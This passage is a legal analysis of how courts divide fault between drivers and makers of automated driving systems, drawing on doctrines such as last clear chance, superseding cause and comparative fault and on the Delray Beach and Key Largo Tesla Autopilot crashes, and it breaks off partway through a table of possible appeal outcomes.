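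Tesla could turn the reasoning in *Loach* against the estate. If the law treats a company as still having the chance it lost by fitting a bad brake, it should also treat a driver as still having the chance he lost by looking elsewhere. Salmond's drunk cart driver cannot excuse himself by saying he was asleep at the critical moment, and it's not obvious why inattention should excuse a car driver. James objected to the same double standard.

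This is a fair complaint, but it does not win the case for Tesla. If courts counted the chances each side ought to have had but lost, Banner's would run out 3.7 seconds before impact and the system's 2.2 seconds before. Tesla would still have had the last chance and would pay everything. It would win under the usual American approach, which counts only chances that actually existed. Banner had such a chance until 3.7 seconds before impact, because he could have looked up. The system, as built, could not reliably respond to the truck at any point. Who bears the whole loss therefore depends on whether a court counts chances that a party ought to have had, and the facts of the crash do not help it decide.

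Mr Justice Anderson rejected a similar argument in the Canadian case *Cook v. Teh*, in a passage that the legal research company Alexi reproduces. The defendant had carelessly created a danger he could not get out of, but wanted to escape liability because the claimant would have avoided the accident by keeping a proper lookout. Anderson called this an attempt to revive last clear chance, which he said had long since disappeared from the law of negligence. He meant that the claimant's inattention could not excuse the defendant completely, though it might still reduce what the defendant owed.

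A maker is also partly responsible for a driver's inattention if it designs a distraction alert that lets the driver keep looking away. The NTSB found that in Ford's BlueCruise, a brief glance at the road ahead reset the alert's timer, so a driver could look away again and again without setting it off. This argument is less persuasive for the Delray Beach crash, because Banner let go of the wheel about two seconds after turning on Autosteer, and no reasonable timer would have run out by then.

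### The last act and the first decision

When Mann's wagon ran over the donkey, the driver decided how fast to go and acted on that decision at more or less the same time. Courts could put his fault and the donkey owner's in order by looking at what each man had done and when. This is harder with an automated system, because the machine acts after its user does, but on decisions its maker made before either of them acted.

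If a court follows the order of acts, the last one belongs to Tesla's product, because Banner turned the system on and the system then steered into the trailer. If it follows the order of decisions, the last one was Banner's, because Tesla had already chosen what the system would detect and where it would engage when he chose to engage it and stop watching. Applied to the same ten seconds, the rule therefore puts the whole loss on Tesla if the court looks at acts and on Banner if it looks at decisions. The judges who developed the rule had no reason to say which order they meant.

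Philbrick, in *Loss Apportionment in Negligence Cases*, explained that the law had concentrated on acts because an act is visible and its simpler consequences are easy to trace. Courts looked for those consequences and paid less attention to the fault behind the act. He thought it right to start from the act, but argued that courts had then traced its consequences by artificial rules without checking them against the original fault. Software makes this habit more misleading. The visible act is a car continuing straight ahead at 69 mph, and any fault of Tesla's lies in engineering decisions that nobody at the scene could see.

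Someone might defend the order of decisions with Bohlen's view that carelessness in a crisis is worse than a lack of precaution, since Banner had one particular road in front of him while Tesla had to plan for every road its customers might use. But Bohlen's view assumes that the earlier party had only a vague idea of the danger. After the Williston crash, Tesla had a specific example and nearly three years to think about it. Banner had about six seconds after the handover to notice the truck and stop.

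### Control as setting the risk

In *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* (2021), Jerrold Soh, a law professor in Singapore, describes control in a way that does not depend on who acted last. Soh starts by distinguishing the engineering meaning of "control" from the legal one, a difference SAE International also warned about. To an engineer, control means determining what a machine physically does, such as its speed and direction. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, Soh says control means being in a position to determine the risk of harm that something poses to others.

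Soh discusses an Australian case in which a company called Apand invited a farm to join a potato-growing experiment and carelessly supplied it with infected seed. Western Australia's import rules then shut out potatoes from neighbouring farms too. The High Court of Australia held that Apand owed those neighbours a duty of care, partly because it controlled the experiment and where it took place. For Soh, it is enough that Apand determined the risk, even though it had not planted the seed or written the import rules.

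A human driver determines the risk from moment to moment by steering and choosing a speed. Soh points out that the makers of an automated driving system determine most of it in advance by deciding how extensively to train the software, how strictly to test it and whether to release it. Owners and fleet operators also have some control. Soh mentions Tesla settings that let users choose how far to exceed the speed limit and how abruptly to change lanes, the most extreme of which the company called "Mad Max". In a sense, he says, everyone is a driver, though in different ways. On this account, Tesla controlled some of the risk at Delray Beach although the company itself steered nothing, and Banner controlled some because he chose the road, the speed and when to hand over control.

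That resolves the puzzle about order, since two parties can control the same risk at different times. It also deals with the bad-brake problem. Soh thinks it would be absurd if a company that put safety drivers in its automated cars, and so became liable for their mistakes, were worse off than one that saved money by not using them. By the same reasoning, a maker could not improve its legal position by leaving out a safeguard.

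Soh's account is less helpful on how much each party should pay. Almost anyone connected with a crash determines some of the risk, including the regulator and whoever designed the junction. Soh accepts that the hard question will usually be how to apportion liability among those who share control, and suggests looking at who had most control over the risk that caused the harm. His model is the English case of *Wright v. Lodge*. A driver had carelessly left her broken-down car on a highway, and Lodge, driving a lorry recklessly, hit it, lost control and crossed into oncoming traffic. The court put the whole blame for the injuries in the oncoming traffic on Lodge. Soh compares Tesla's system to Lodge, but Lodge was to blame because he drove recklessly, and a program can't be reckless. A court would have to find that the company was reckless, and selling a lawful product with a warning does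 not much resemble Lodge's driving.

### Is a bad handover a superseding cause?

The maker can also argue that the handover was a superseding cause. According to the case law in Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a page on one of California's standard jury instructions, a superseding cause relieves an earlier party of liability even if that party's carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. Tesla could argue that it built its system for divided highways, told drivers so, and should not be liable when someone uses it elsewhere.

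The argument fits best when the injured person is someone other than the driver, such as a passenger. If the driver is the claimant, his bad handover counts as contributory negligence, and courts already have rules for that.

Section 447 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* makes the argument difficult. A later careless act does not relieve the earlier party if:

1. the earlier party should have realised that someone might act that way;
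2. a reasonable person who knew the situation would not find the act highly extraordinary; or
3. the act was a normal consequence of the situation the earlier party created, and the person did not do it in an extraordinarily careless way.

Any one of these is enough, and Tesla would have trouble with all of them. Its own warning counts against it, because a company that tells drivers not to use Autosteer where there is cross-traffic must have realised that some would, and after the Williston crash Tesla knew that one had. Turning the system on in the wrong place and looking away for eight seconds is not extraordinary enough to relieve the maker, though tying a weight to the wheel and climbing into the back seat might be.

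The Court of Appeals of Maryland, in *Pittway Corporation, et al. and The Ryland Group v. Stephon Collins* (2009), considered a safety device with a known limit. In 1989 a house builder had installed mains-powered smoke alarms with no backup battery. Nine years later a storm cut off the electricity, and boys sleeping in the basement left a candle burning. The candle started a fire, the alarm did not sound, and two of the boys died. The landlords had turned the basement into windowless rooms without a permit, and the alarm's makers and the builder argued that all this later carelessness relieved them of liability.

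The court refused to dismiss the claims at that stage, because a later act is likely to supersede earlier carelessness only if it is unusual and extraordinary and the careless party could not have anticipated it. The court did not decide that the makers were liable. Still, the facts suggest why blaming a later act often fails. The power cut that disabled the alarm was also the boys' reason for lighting candles, so the alarm stopped working just when a fire was more likely. Automatic steering has a similar problem, since it gives drivers a reason to stop watching the road, and some will do so where the system cannot cope.

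A more ambitious argument treats the machine itself as the superseding cause. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the Texas Law Review, reports a suggestion that systems which learn from experience may be so unpredictable that their behaviour breaks the causal link to their makers. Soh replies, convincingly, that a maker does not have to foresee the exact mistake, only that someone could get hurt if the maker is careless, and that this is easier to foresee when a system is known to be unpredictable. The suggestion would not help Tesla at Delray Beach anyway, because the company had described the limit in advance.

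### When responsibility passes to someone else

Section 452 of the Restatement covers a related situation, in which a second person could have prevented the harm but did not. The first person normally remains liable, unless the duty to prevent the harm has shifted completely to the second person "because of lapse of time or otherwise".

The South Dakota Supreme Court applied the exception in *Braun v. New Hope Township* (2002). A farm worker pulled up a "road closed" sign to get a wide implement past it, and broke the post. He and a farmer, Scott Rozell, could only prop the sign against some rocks, and Rozell promised to come back and fix it but forgot. The township put the sign up again, but at the side of the road instead of in the middle, and about three weeks later Larry Braun drove into the washout beyond it. The court held that responsibility had shifted to the township, which had a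 statutory duty to mark the danger and had taken on the job. One judge dissented, arguing that a jury should decide whether three weeks was long enough for responsibility to shift.

The court also quoted an example from the Restatement that looks much like a handover. A workman forgets to put flares beside a trench, remembers on the way home and goes back. His foreman tells him to go home and promises to see to it, then forgets too. A traveller drives into the trench, and the workman is not liable because the foreman had accepted the task.

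With driver assistance, the maker gives no such promise. Tesla told Banner, through Autosteer's display, to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over at any time. With self-driving, the maker tells the driver that the system will watch the road, at least within its operating conditions, so a driver who hands over control has a strong claim to be in the workman's position. Advertising could blur this distinction. Banner's estate said that Tesla had marketed the car with a "full self-driving capability package", though Tesla replied that he had declined to buy that option.

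Tesla might prefer to compare Banner to the foreman, since he had to agree to pay attention before he could use Autosteer. This argument is reasonable against Banner but much weaker against a bystander who had agreed to nothing. The foreman also knew about a particular unguarded trench, while Banner had accepted a general description of suitable roads. And South Dakota's court relied partly on the earlier parties no longer having a part in the danger once the township stepped in, whereas a carmaker that can change a car's software after selling it can still deal with the danger.

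### A handover with no chance left

Suppose a driver looks up one second before an unavoidable collision and switches the system on. At 69 mph the car is about 31 m from the obstacle, less than half the distance it needs to stop. The system is steering when the car hits, but it never had a chance to avoid the collision. Under the last clear chance doctrine, the driver could not use that final second to recover damages from the maker, because, as James noted, the defendant needed a complete opportunity to prevent the accident.

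This leaves out how badly people get hurt. If the system braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the driver engaged it, the car would hit at about 51 mph instead of 69, with a little over half the energy. If the system detected the obstacle and could have braked but didn't, its maker should arguably answer for the extra injury, though not for the collision. A court would need medical evidence to separate the extra injury from the harm the slower crash would have caused anyway, and sometimes that would be impossible.

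The driver used part of that second to press a button instead of the brake. The car travels 15 m in half a second. James wrote that someone in a sudden dilemma commits no fresh wrong if he acts as prudently as people generally do, even if his choice turns out badly. Most people would brake, so that principle might not help this driver much today. He would have a better case if drivers had good reason to believe that the system brakes sooner and harder than they can.

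His earlier carelessness still counts in either case. If the collision became unavoidable because he was speeding or looking at his phone, the handover did not cause it and should not excuse him. A rule that blamed whoever was in control at impact would let him escape blame by pressing a button at the last second, and would let a maker escape it by designing a system that switched itself off just before impact.

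## How do courts divide fault by percentage today?

Most courts no longer have to put the whole loss on either the driver or the maker. Under comparative fault, which American judges often call comparative negligence, they can find that both contributed to a crash, assign each a percentage of the blame and adjust the damages to match. The court doesn't need to decide who acted last. But the jury has to set each party's percentage, and local law then determines how those percentages affect what each party pays or recovers.

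### From all or nothing to shares

In Britain, Parliament made the change with the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*. Under section 1, claimants who were partly at fault keep their claim, but the court reduces their damages by what it thinks "just and equitable" given their share of the responsibility. The court must also record what the full damages would have been, so anyone can see the size of the reduction. The Act has no formula for the reduction. It also has no clause on the last opportunity rule, but that rule had lost its purpose, and English judges soon stopped relying on it.

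The legal scholar Steele points out that the first draft would have divided liability among everyone whose fault had caused the loss, with each of them potentially liable to the others. The final version only reduces what a careless claimant recovers, and separate legislation governs how two wrongdoers share the damages.

American states adopted comparative fault one by one, most of them by statute. Florida's legislature passed a general comparative fault law in 1943, but the governor vetoed it. The Supreme Court of Florida made the change itself in *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973), reasoning that judges had introduced the old rule barring partly at-fault plaintiffs from recovering damages and could therefore remove it. On the usual historical account, the rule had protected young industries, especially transport, and the court thought they no longer needed that protection. One judge dissented because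 he thought only the legislature could make the change.

California followed in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975). In 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles, and a taxi traveling at about 30 mph went through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found that the taxi was going too fast and that Li had turned when it was dangerously close. Under the old rule, her carelessness meant that she recovered nothing. The Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment and held that in a system based on fault, the extent of a party's fault should govern the extent of its liability.

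James suspected in 1938 that juries were quietly reducing damages instead of denying them. Both courts accepted that this happened but did not see it as a reason to keep the old rule. If jurors were going to divide the loss anyway, it was better for them to do so openly and with instructions.

### Pure and modified systems

Florida and California chose a pure system, in which a claimant's damages fall by the claimant's percentage of fault, however high. In the Florida court's example, a claimant who is 80 per cent responsible for an accident loses $20,000, while the defendant, who is 20 per cent responsible, is unhurt. The defendant pays $4,000. The court reasoned that defendants should pay for the damage they cause, regardless of how much they suffer themselves, even if this means that the more careless person receives money from the less careless one.

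A modified system works the same way up to a threshold, beyond which the claimant gets nothing. In some states a claimant must be less at fault than the defendant, so 49 per cent is acceptable and 50 is too much. In a larger group a claimant can recover at 50 per cent but not at 51. Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, counted the states as they stood in April 2019:

| System | States in 2019 | Claimant 50% at fault | Claimant 70% at fault |
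|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 12 | Recovers half | Recovers 30% |
| Modified, barred at 50% | 10 | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |
| Modified, barred above 50% | 23 | Recovers half | Recovers nothing |
| Old bar | 4, plus the District of Columbia | Recovers nothing | Recovers nothing |

South Dakota makes up the fifty. It lets a claimant recover reduced damages only if the claimant's negligence was slight compared with the defendant's.

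Florida moved from the first row to the third in 2023. Its current statute, *Comparative fault* (Florida Senate, 2026), denies any damages to a party more than 50 per cent at fault for their own harm, so the claimant in the 1973 court's example would get nothing there today. The rule applies to claims about defective products as well as to ordinary negligence. The law firm Wilson Elser, in *Florida's New Tort Reform Package*, counted 34 states that already had some kind of modified system, which agrees with Votruba's lists. Jeremy Banner's family sued Tesla in 2019, before the change, so the pure rule probably governed their claim.

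The main argument for a threshold is the moral claim that people should not collect damages from someone less to blame than they are. That has some appeal, but I think the court in *Li* was right about the threshold's practical drawback.

 

In a state that bars claimants who are 50 per cent or more at fault, a single percentage point can be worth a large sum of money. A claimant who is 49 per cent at fault recovers 51 per cent of the loss, but one who is 50 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Wisconsin had a threshold of this kind, and its courts heard many appeals on whether the claimant's negligence had equalled the defendant's.

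### What became of the last chance

The Florida and California courts both dropped the last clear chance doctrine briefly. The Florida judges wrote that it would "of course" no longer apply. The California judges explained that keeping it after claimants' own negligence no longer barred recovery would give careless claimants a windfall. Several other states with comparative fault kept the doctrine, at least for a time.

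In the Missouri case *Gustafson v. Benda* (1983), a motorcycle was passing a car near a T-junction when the car turned left into it. The dispute was about when the rider's "imminent peril" began. An earlier decision had defined it as starting when the car physically began to turn, and under that definition the rider lost. The state's supreme court adopted comparative fault rather than look for a better definition, so the exact start of the danger no longer decided the whole case.

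The American Law Institute also took this approach in the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on apportionment replaced the corresponding parts of the earlier Restatement. Section 3 abolishes the special doctrines that treated careless claimants more leniently, including last clear chance. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but lawyers cite it widely.

The facts behind the doctrine still matter, because section 8 lists two kinds of factor for setting each person's share:

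1. the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including how far the person was aware of the risk or indifferent to it, and any intent to cause the harm; and
2. the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

The timing of a handover can affect both the driver's awareness of the risk and the strength of the causal link to the harm. A driver who switches on automatic steering after seeing a truck pull out knows of a particular danger, while one who switches it on along an empty road and then looks down ignores a more general one. A jury could reasonably give the first driver a larger share of fault, even if both cars hit a truck ten seconds later. The official comment to section 8 lists timing among the factors that affect causal strength, along with how remote the conduct was and how well the harm matched the risk.

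These factors conflict at Delray Beach. Banner's decisions came within seconds of the crash, which ties them closely to it, while Tesla's came years earlier. But a collision with a crossing truck is exactly the harm to expect from letting Autosteer run on a road with cross-traffic, so the gap in time weakens the case against Tesla only a little.

Neither factor has a set weight, so the law does not automatically reduce a party's share of fault for a decision made three years before a crash or increase it for one made three seconds before. Abraham and White (2025) identify at least half a dozen tort doctrines that deal with wrongs committed one after another, including last clear chance and comparative negligence, and argue that the doctrines are inconsistent. Section 8 does not resolve the inconsistency. It leaves the division of fault to the jury, and appeal courts are reluctant to change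 the result. Votruba quotes the Supreme Court of Minnesota, which will leave a jury's division alone unless the evidence plainly fails to support it.

Causation is also a separate requirement. The Supreme Court of Florida warned that a claimant cannot recover from a defendant who could not have prevented the injury by taking due care. So if a driver hands control to an AI one second before an unavoidable collision, the AI maker's share of the fault is zero, unless an earlier fault by the maker helped make the collision unavoidable.

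### Comparing a careless driver with a defective product

The maker of a defective product can be strictly liable without having been careless, so a jury has no obvious way to divide 100 per cent of the responsibility between the maker and a negligent driver.

The leading case began early on 31 October 1970, when Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal divider fence on a Los Angeles freeway at between 50 and 70 mph. The car spun, the driver's door flew open and Daly was thrown out. He died of head injuries, though both sides agreed that he would probably have had only minor injuries if he had stayed inside. His widow and children sued General Motors and the companies that had supplied the car. They argued that the door opened because part of the fence pressed its exposed push button. The defendants' experts replied that the impact would have opened the door with any type of latch. The defendants also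 showed that Daly was drunk and had not fastened his seat belt or locked the door.

The jury found for the defendants, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). Under the law at the time of the trial, a driver's ordinary carelessness was no defence to a strict liability claim, and the jury might have treated it as one. For later trials, the court extended comparative fault to defective products. Makers would now owe less to careless users, who had previously recovered in full, while users who had unreasonably taken a risk they knew about could recover part of their damages instead of nothing.

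Opponents said the court was comparing unlike things. Justice Jefferson, who disagreed with this part of the decision, imagined asking a jury to add a quart of milk to a three-foot metal bar, call the total 100 per cent, and work out what percentage each contributed. He wrote that jurors would certainly produce a number, but it would be a guess.

The majority conceded that "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" might describe the exercise better than "comparative fault". But they pointed out that juries had long done something similar in maritime cases. A shipowner is strictly liable to a sailor injured because a ship was unseaworthy, and the sailor's own carelessness reduces the damages. The court suggested that trial judges could borrow the maritime verdict form, which takes a jury through the decision in stages:

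1. Was the ship unseaworthy in one of the ways alleged, and did that help cause the injury?
2. Did the claimant's own negligence also help cause it, and in what way?
3. If so, to what extent, as a percentage?
4. What were the claimant's total damages, ignoring that negligence?

The judge then makes the deduction. The form keeps the jury from confusing the size of the loss with the blame for it, but it doesn't help the jury answer the third question, which is the subject of Jefferson's objection.

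Justice Clark, who signed the majority opinion, saw a wider problem than Jefferson did. Suppose three drivers collide at a junction, one drunk, one speeding and one who has gone through a stop signal. Clark saw no logical way to show that their shares should be 10, 30 and 60 per cent, or any other figures. Because all three were negligent, the problem arises even when strict liability is not involved. He proposed instead to cut every negligent claimant's damages by the same percentage, such as 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

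Votruba's experiment supports doubts that people divide fault consistently. She gave 210 American adults a short story about Rick, who speeds in fog on a wet road and hits a bus that has run out of fuel and partly blocks the road. The participants divided responsibility among Rick's driving, the bus, the weather, luck and anything else. Of those who thought Rick negligent, 26 per cent gave him less than half the responsibility, 16 per cent gave him exactly half and 58 per cent gave him more. The average was 63 per cent, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 100.

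People also preferred multiples of ten. This matters in a modified system because a juror who thinks the blame is roughly equal will probably write 50, and a claimant with a 50% share recovers half the loss in some states and nothing in others. Real jurors hear far more evidence, discuss it with each other and generally cannot assign a share of fault to the fog, so their final figures may vary less than these.

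Clark was right that the problem is general, and his discount would make settlements easier to predict. But it would take the same amount from a driver who glanced at a road sign as from one who fell asleep drunk, which seems a serious drawback to accept for consistency. Rough shares of fault can still distinguish between those two drivers.

Jefferson's objection is strongest for manufacturing defects. If a sensor fails because of one bad solder joint from a well-run factory, there may be no bad decision to compare with the driver's. The objection is weaker when the complaint is about design, as in the Delray Beach case, because the evidence usually includes what the maker knew and what else it could have built. A jury can compare Tesla's choice to let Autosteer start on that road with Banner's choice to start it there. British legislation on self-driving cars avoids this problem by treating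 the vehicle's behaviour as the fault of whoever must pay.

Some defects make injuries worse without causing the crash, as the Daly family alleged. Bublick's *The Tort-Proof Plaintiff* examines such claims where the driver was drunk. The maker is liable only for the extra injury, but Florida juries must consider the fault of everyone who contributed to the accident when they divide responsibility for it. The state's legislature set this rule in 2011, overruling a decision of the state's supreme court and rejecting the argument that the driver's fault in causing the crash is irrelevant to the extra injury. So if a driver hands over control a second before an unavoidable crash and the system carelessly fails to brake, a Florida jury dividing responsibility for the extra injury must also consider why the crash had become unavoidable.

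### Who goes on the verdict form

Jurors write each party's percentage of fault on a verdict form. When a machine makes a mistake, they write a figure next to the maker's name. The form may also list the driver, another motorist, an employer or the supplier of a faulty part.

The verdict form can list people who are not part of the lawsuit. In Florida, a defendant who wants to put some of the fault on an absent person must say so in its pleadings, identify or describe that person, and prove at trial that their fault helped cause the injury. This matters when a driver has already settled with the victim and the manufacturer faces trial alone. Tesla did so in the Florida case where a jury put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on the company.

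Adding a name to the verdict form changes everyone's share. Suppose a jury in a case like Banner's put 50 per cent of the fault on the truck driver, 30 on Banner and 20 on Tesla. If the truck driver were left off the form and the jury kept the other two in the same proportion, Banner would have 60 per cent and Tesla 40. Under Florida's present rule, Banner's estate would then recover nothing, because his share would be over half. With the truck driver on the form, the estate could recover 20 per cent of the loss from Tesla and seek another 50 from the truck driver or his employer. Under a pure system, leaving the truck driver off would double what Tesla paid.

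The amount a defendant pays may differ from its share of the fault. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own percentage, and the claimant has to collect the rest from the others. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, who can then seek contribution, meaning repayment of the others' shares. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes the traditional rule in Pennsylvania, where a claimant could collect the entire judgment from one wrongdoer but, once paid, could not pursue the others.

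Joint and several liability was the old common-law rule, but many states have moved towards several liability, and Florida's statute now requires it in most negligence and product cases. In California, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering.

### One loss under six rules

Suppose a driver hands control to an automated system, a crash follows, and the loss is $1,000,000. A jury finds the driver 70 per cent at fault and the system's maker 30 per cent. The injured person may be the driver, who sues the maker for negligence, or a bystander who did nothing wrong.

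| Injured person | Rule | Maker pays the injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Old bar | Nothing |
| Driver | Old bar, but last clear chance applies | $1,000,000 |
| Driver | Pure comparative fault | $300,000 |
| Driver | Modified comparative fault | Nothing |
| Bystander | Several liability | $300,000 |
| Bystander | Joint and several liability | $1,000,000, then seeks $700,000 from the driver |

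The jury's finding is the same in every row, but the maker pays anything from nothing to the whole loss. The legal system can therefore matter more than the percentage. If the jury lowered the driver's share of fault from 70 per cent to 60, he would recover $100,000 more in California but still recover nothing in Florida. At 50 per cent, he would recover $500,000 in either state. At 51 per cent, he would recover $490,000 in California and nothing in Florida.

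How much the bystander collects can depend on whether the driver can pay. If the driver has $100,000 of insurance and no other assets, the bystander collects only $400,000 of the $1,000,000 in damages under several liability. Under joint and several liability, the bystander collects the full $1,000,000, but the maker recovers only $100,000 of it from the driver, so a company that was 30 per cent at fault bears 90 per cent of the loss.

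## What have courts and juries decided after real crashes?

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, assigned 33 per cent of the blame for a fatal crash to Tesla, whose system was steering the car, and the rest to the driver. Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages, and has appealed. Few juries have made this kind of decision because most lawsuits over automated driving are settled or dismissed, so lawyers and carmakers have followed this verdict closely.

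### The crash at Key Largo

George McGee regularly drove about 100 miles from Boca Raton to Key Largo, and he bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019 thinking Autopilot would help with the drive. On 25 April 2019, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road with little lighting. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he then pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph. This overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, but the car kept steering itself.

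The driver was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached for it on the floor. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction where the road ended and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

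The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm about them and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before impact, Autopilot switched itself off without recording a reason and showed a visual alert. By then the car was about 46 m from the Tahoe, and nobody could have stopped it in time. A car at 62 mph needs about 55 m to stop with the braking force assumed earlier for Delray Beach.

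McGee had a much better chance than Banner to prevent his crash. Banner had to react to a truck that was still rolling past its stop sign. McGee was approaching a fixed junction on a road he knew. He admitted that if he had been looking, he would have seen it from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

The claimants' own expert accepted that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. Judge Beth Bloom still sent the case to a jury, because Florida law allows an injury to have several proximate causes and does not require any of them to be the main one. A court that considered only who had the last chance to avoid the crash might have ruled for Tesla without a trial.

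### Two explanations of the same crash

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argued in their suit against Tesla that Autopilot's design and warnings were defective. They did not deny that McGee had been careless. They had sued him separately and settled, Fortune (2025) reported.

Part of the claimants' complaint was that the car let McGee use Autosteer on Card Sound Road, although Tesla's manual said the feature was for highways and limited-access roads. They wanted a geofence, a software restriction that would have kept Autosteer off roads it was not designed for. Their engineering expert, Alan Moore, said Tesla already had the technology to do this on that road. The 45 mph limit supports his claim, since the software was already treating Card Sound Road differently from a motorway.

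They also complained about how the car checked that McGee was paying attention. It measured force on the steering wheel and gave audible warnings if it detected none. A driver who ignored them received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car into park and back into drive. McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in three months, some less than ten minutes apart, and often pulled over, reset the system and carried on. He had had one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash, and one more warning would have triggered another.

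Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that he had been driving the car himself for at least the last 20 seconds, with a foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel. It said no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances, and that its emergency braking was designed only for vehicles ahead in the same lane. About 66 seconds before impact, the car had also displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator.

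McGee had a hand on the wheel while he felt around on the floor for his phone, and the car treated the pressure as a sign that he was paying attention. This helps Tesla show that he was in control, but it also supports the complaint about monitoring. A camera tracking his eyes might have detected that he wasn't watching the road. Tesla called that speculation and said that a warning would not have changed the behaviour of someone so reckless.

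Tesla's more general defence on the geofence was that its customers were "far safer" choosing for themselves when to use Autopilot, as it said in a 2023 post quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). That may be true of careful drivers, who would lose a useful feature on ordinary roads if Autopilot were geofenced. But Benavides Leon and Angulo had no say in the choice, and McGee's record of strikeouts suggests that he was not choosing well.

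### Would a different design have helped?

Causation was the weakest part of the claimants' case. People dropped phones and ran stop signs before Autopilot existed, and other drivers had run the Card Sound Road stop sign without using Autopilot. Mary Cummings, the claimants' other main expert, admitted it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car. The experts also accepted that a geofence would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator.

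They answered that Autopilot had changed how McGee behaved. He testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Cummings thought that he had become complacent, and that a longer suspension after repeated strikeouts, like the one Tesla introduced in a 2023 recall, would probably have kept Autopilot off that day. They argued that he might have been more careful about looking away from the road to find a phone if the car had not been steering for him.

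McGee's own evidence was mixed, because he also said he had known that the car wouldn't stop at stop signs and that watching for them was his job. Someone can know this and still feel that the car will probably cope. Judge Bloom decided that the claimants did not have to rule out every other possibility, and that a jury could reasonably find Autopilot's design had been a substantial cause.

The judge dismissed two other claims before trial. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the claimants had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the design. They suggested that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but the judge would not let the claim proceed just because the technology was new.

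### A third of the blame

On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for the death of Benavides Leon. Because Florida makes each party pay only its own share, Tesla owed about $42.6 million in compensation. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

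It is hard to know what the jury based the 33 per cent on. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, pointed out that the case went to trial only on strict liability, so the jury did not need to find that Tesla had been careless to make it pay compensation. The jurors also heard several theories about what was wrong with the car, and the figure does not show whether they blamed the missing geofence, the weak monitoring, the brakes, the warnings or some mixture.

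The 33 per cent is Tesla's share of responsibility, not how sure the jury was that Tesla helped cause the crash. Jurors are supposed to decide first whether a defect helped cause the crash, and only then how to divide responsibility. If they had thought it two-thirds likely that Tesla had nothing to do with it, they should have awarded nothing against the company. Jurors' doubts about causation may well affect the percentage they choose, but we can't tell from the verdict whether that happened here.

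Tesla argued that McGee's share of the blame should have been much closer to 100 per cent. That is a reasonable position, since he was speeding in the dark and looking at the floor. But the jury did assign twice as much blame to him as to Tesla. More than four-fifths of the award was punitive damages, so its size can give the false impression that the jury found Tesla mostly at fault.

WSHB, an American law firm writing from the defence side, thought Tesla's marketing was a major reason for the punitive award. Jurors heard that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had talked of "superhuman sensors" and said that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. McGee said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car, so they are weak evidence of why he looked down, though better evidence of what Tesla encouraged drivers in general to believe. Jurors also heard a dispute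 about how Tesla had handled the crash data, which Tesla says unfairly turned them against it.

### The attempt to overturn the verdict

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek (2026). After the verdict, the company asked Judge Bloom to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial or cut the damages. She refused on 20 February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" the jury's findings and that Tesla had offered no new arguments.

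Tesla then appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upheld the finding of liability, they wanted it to remove or at least reduce the punitive damages. They argued that excessive punitive awards discourage useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed its own brief on 9 July, still listed the appeal as pending in August.

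Part of the dispute is over how to calculate the cap on punitive damages, which Florida generally sets at three times the compensation. The states and Tesla say this means the compensation Tesla itself owes after the deduction for McGee's fault, $42.6 million, which would make the cap about $128 million. If the court used the full $129 million loss instead, the cap would be $387 million, well above the award. On Tesla's reading, the driver's share of fault therefore reduces both the compensation the company owes and the cap on punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages in this case to the amount of compensation it owes.

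| Possible result of the appeal | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands in full | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
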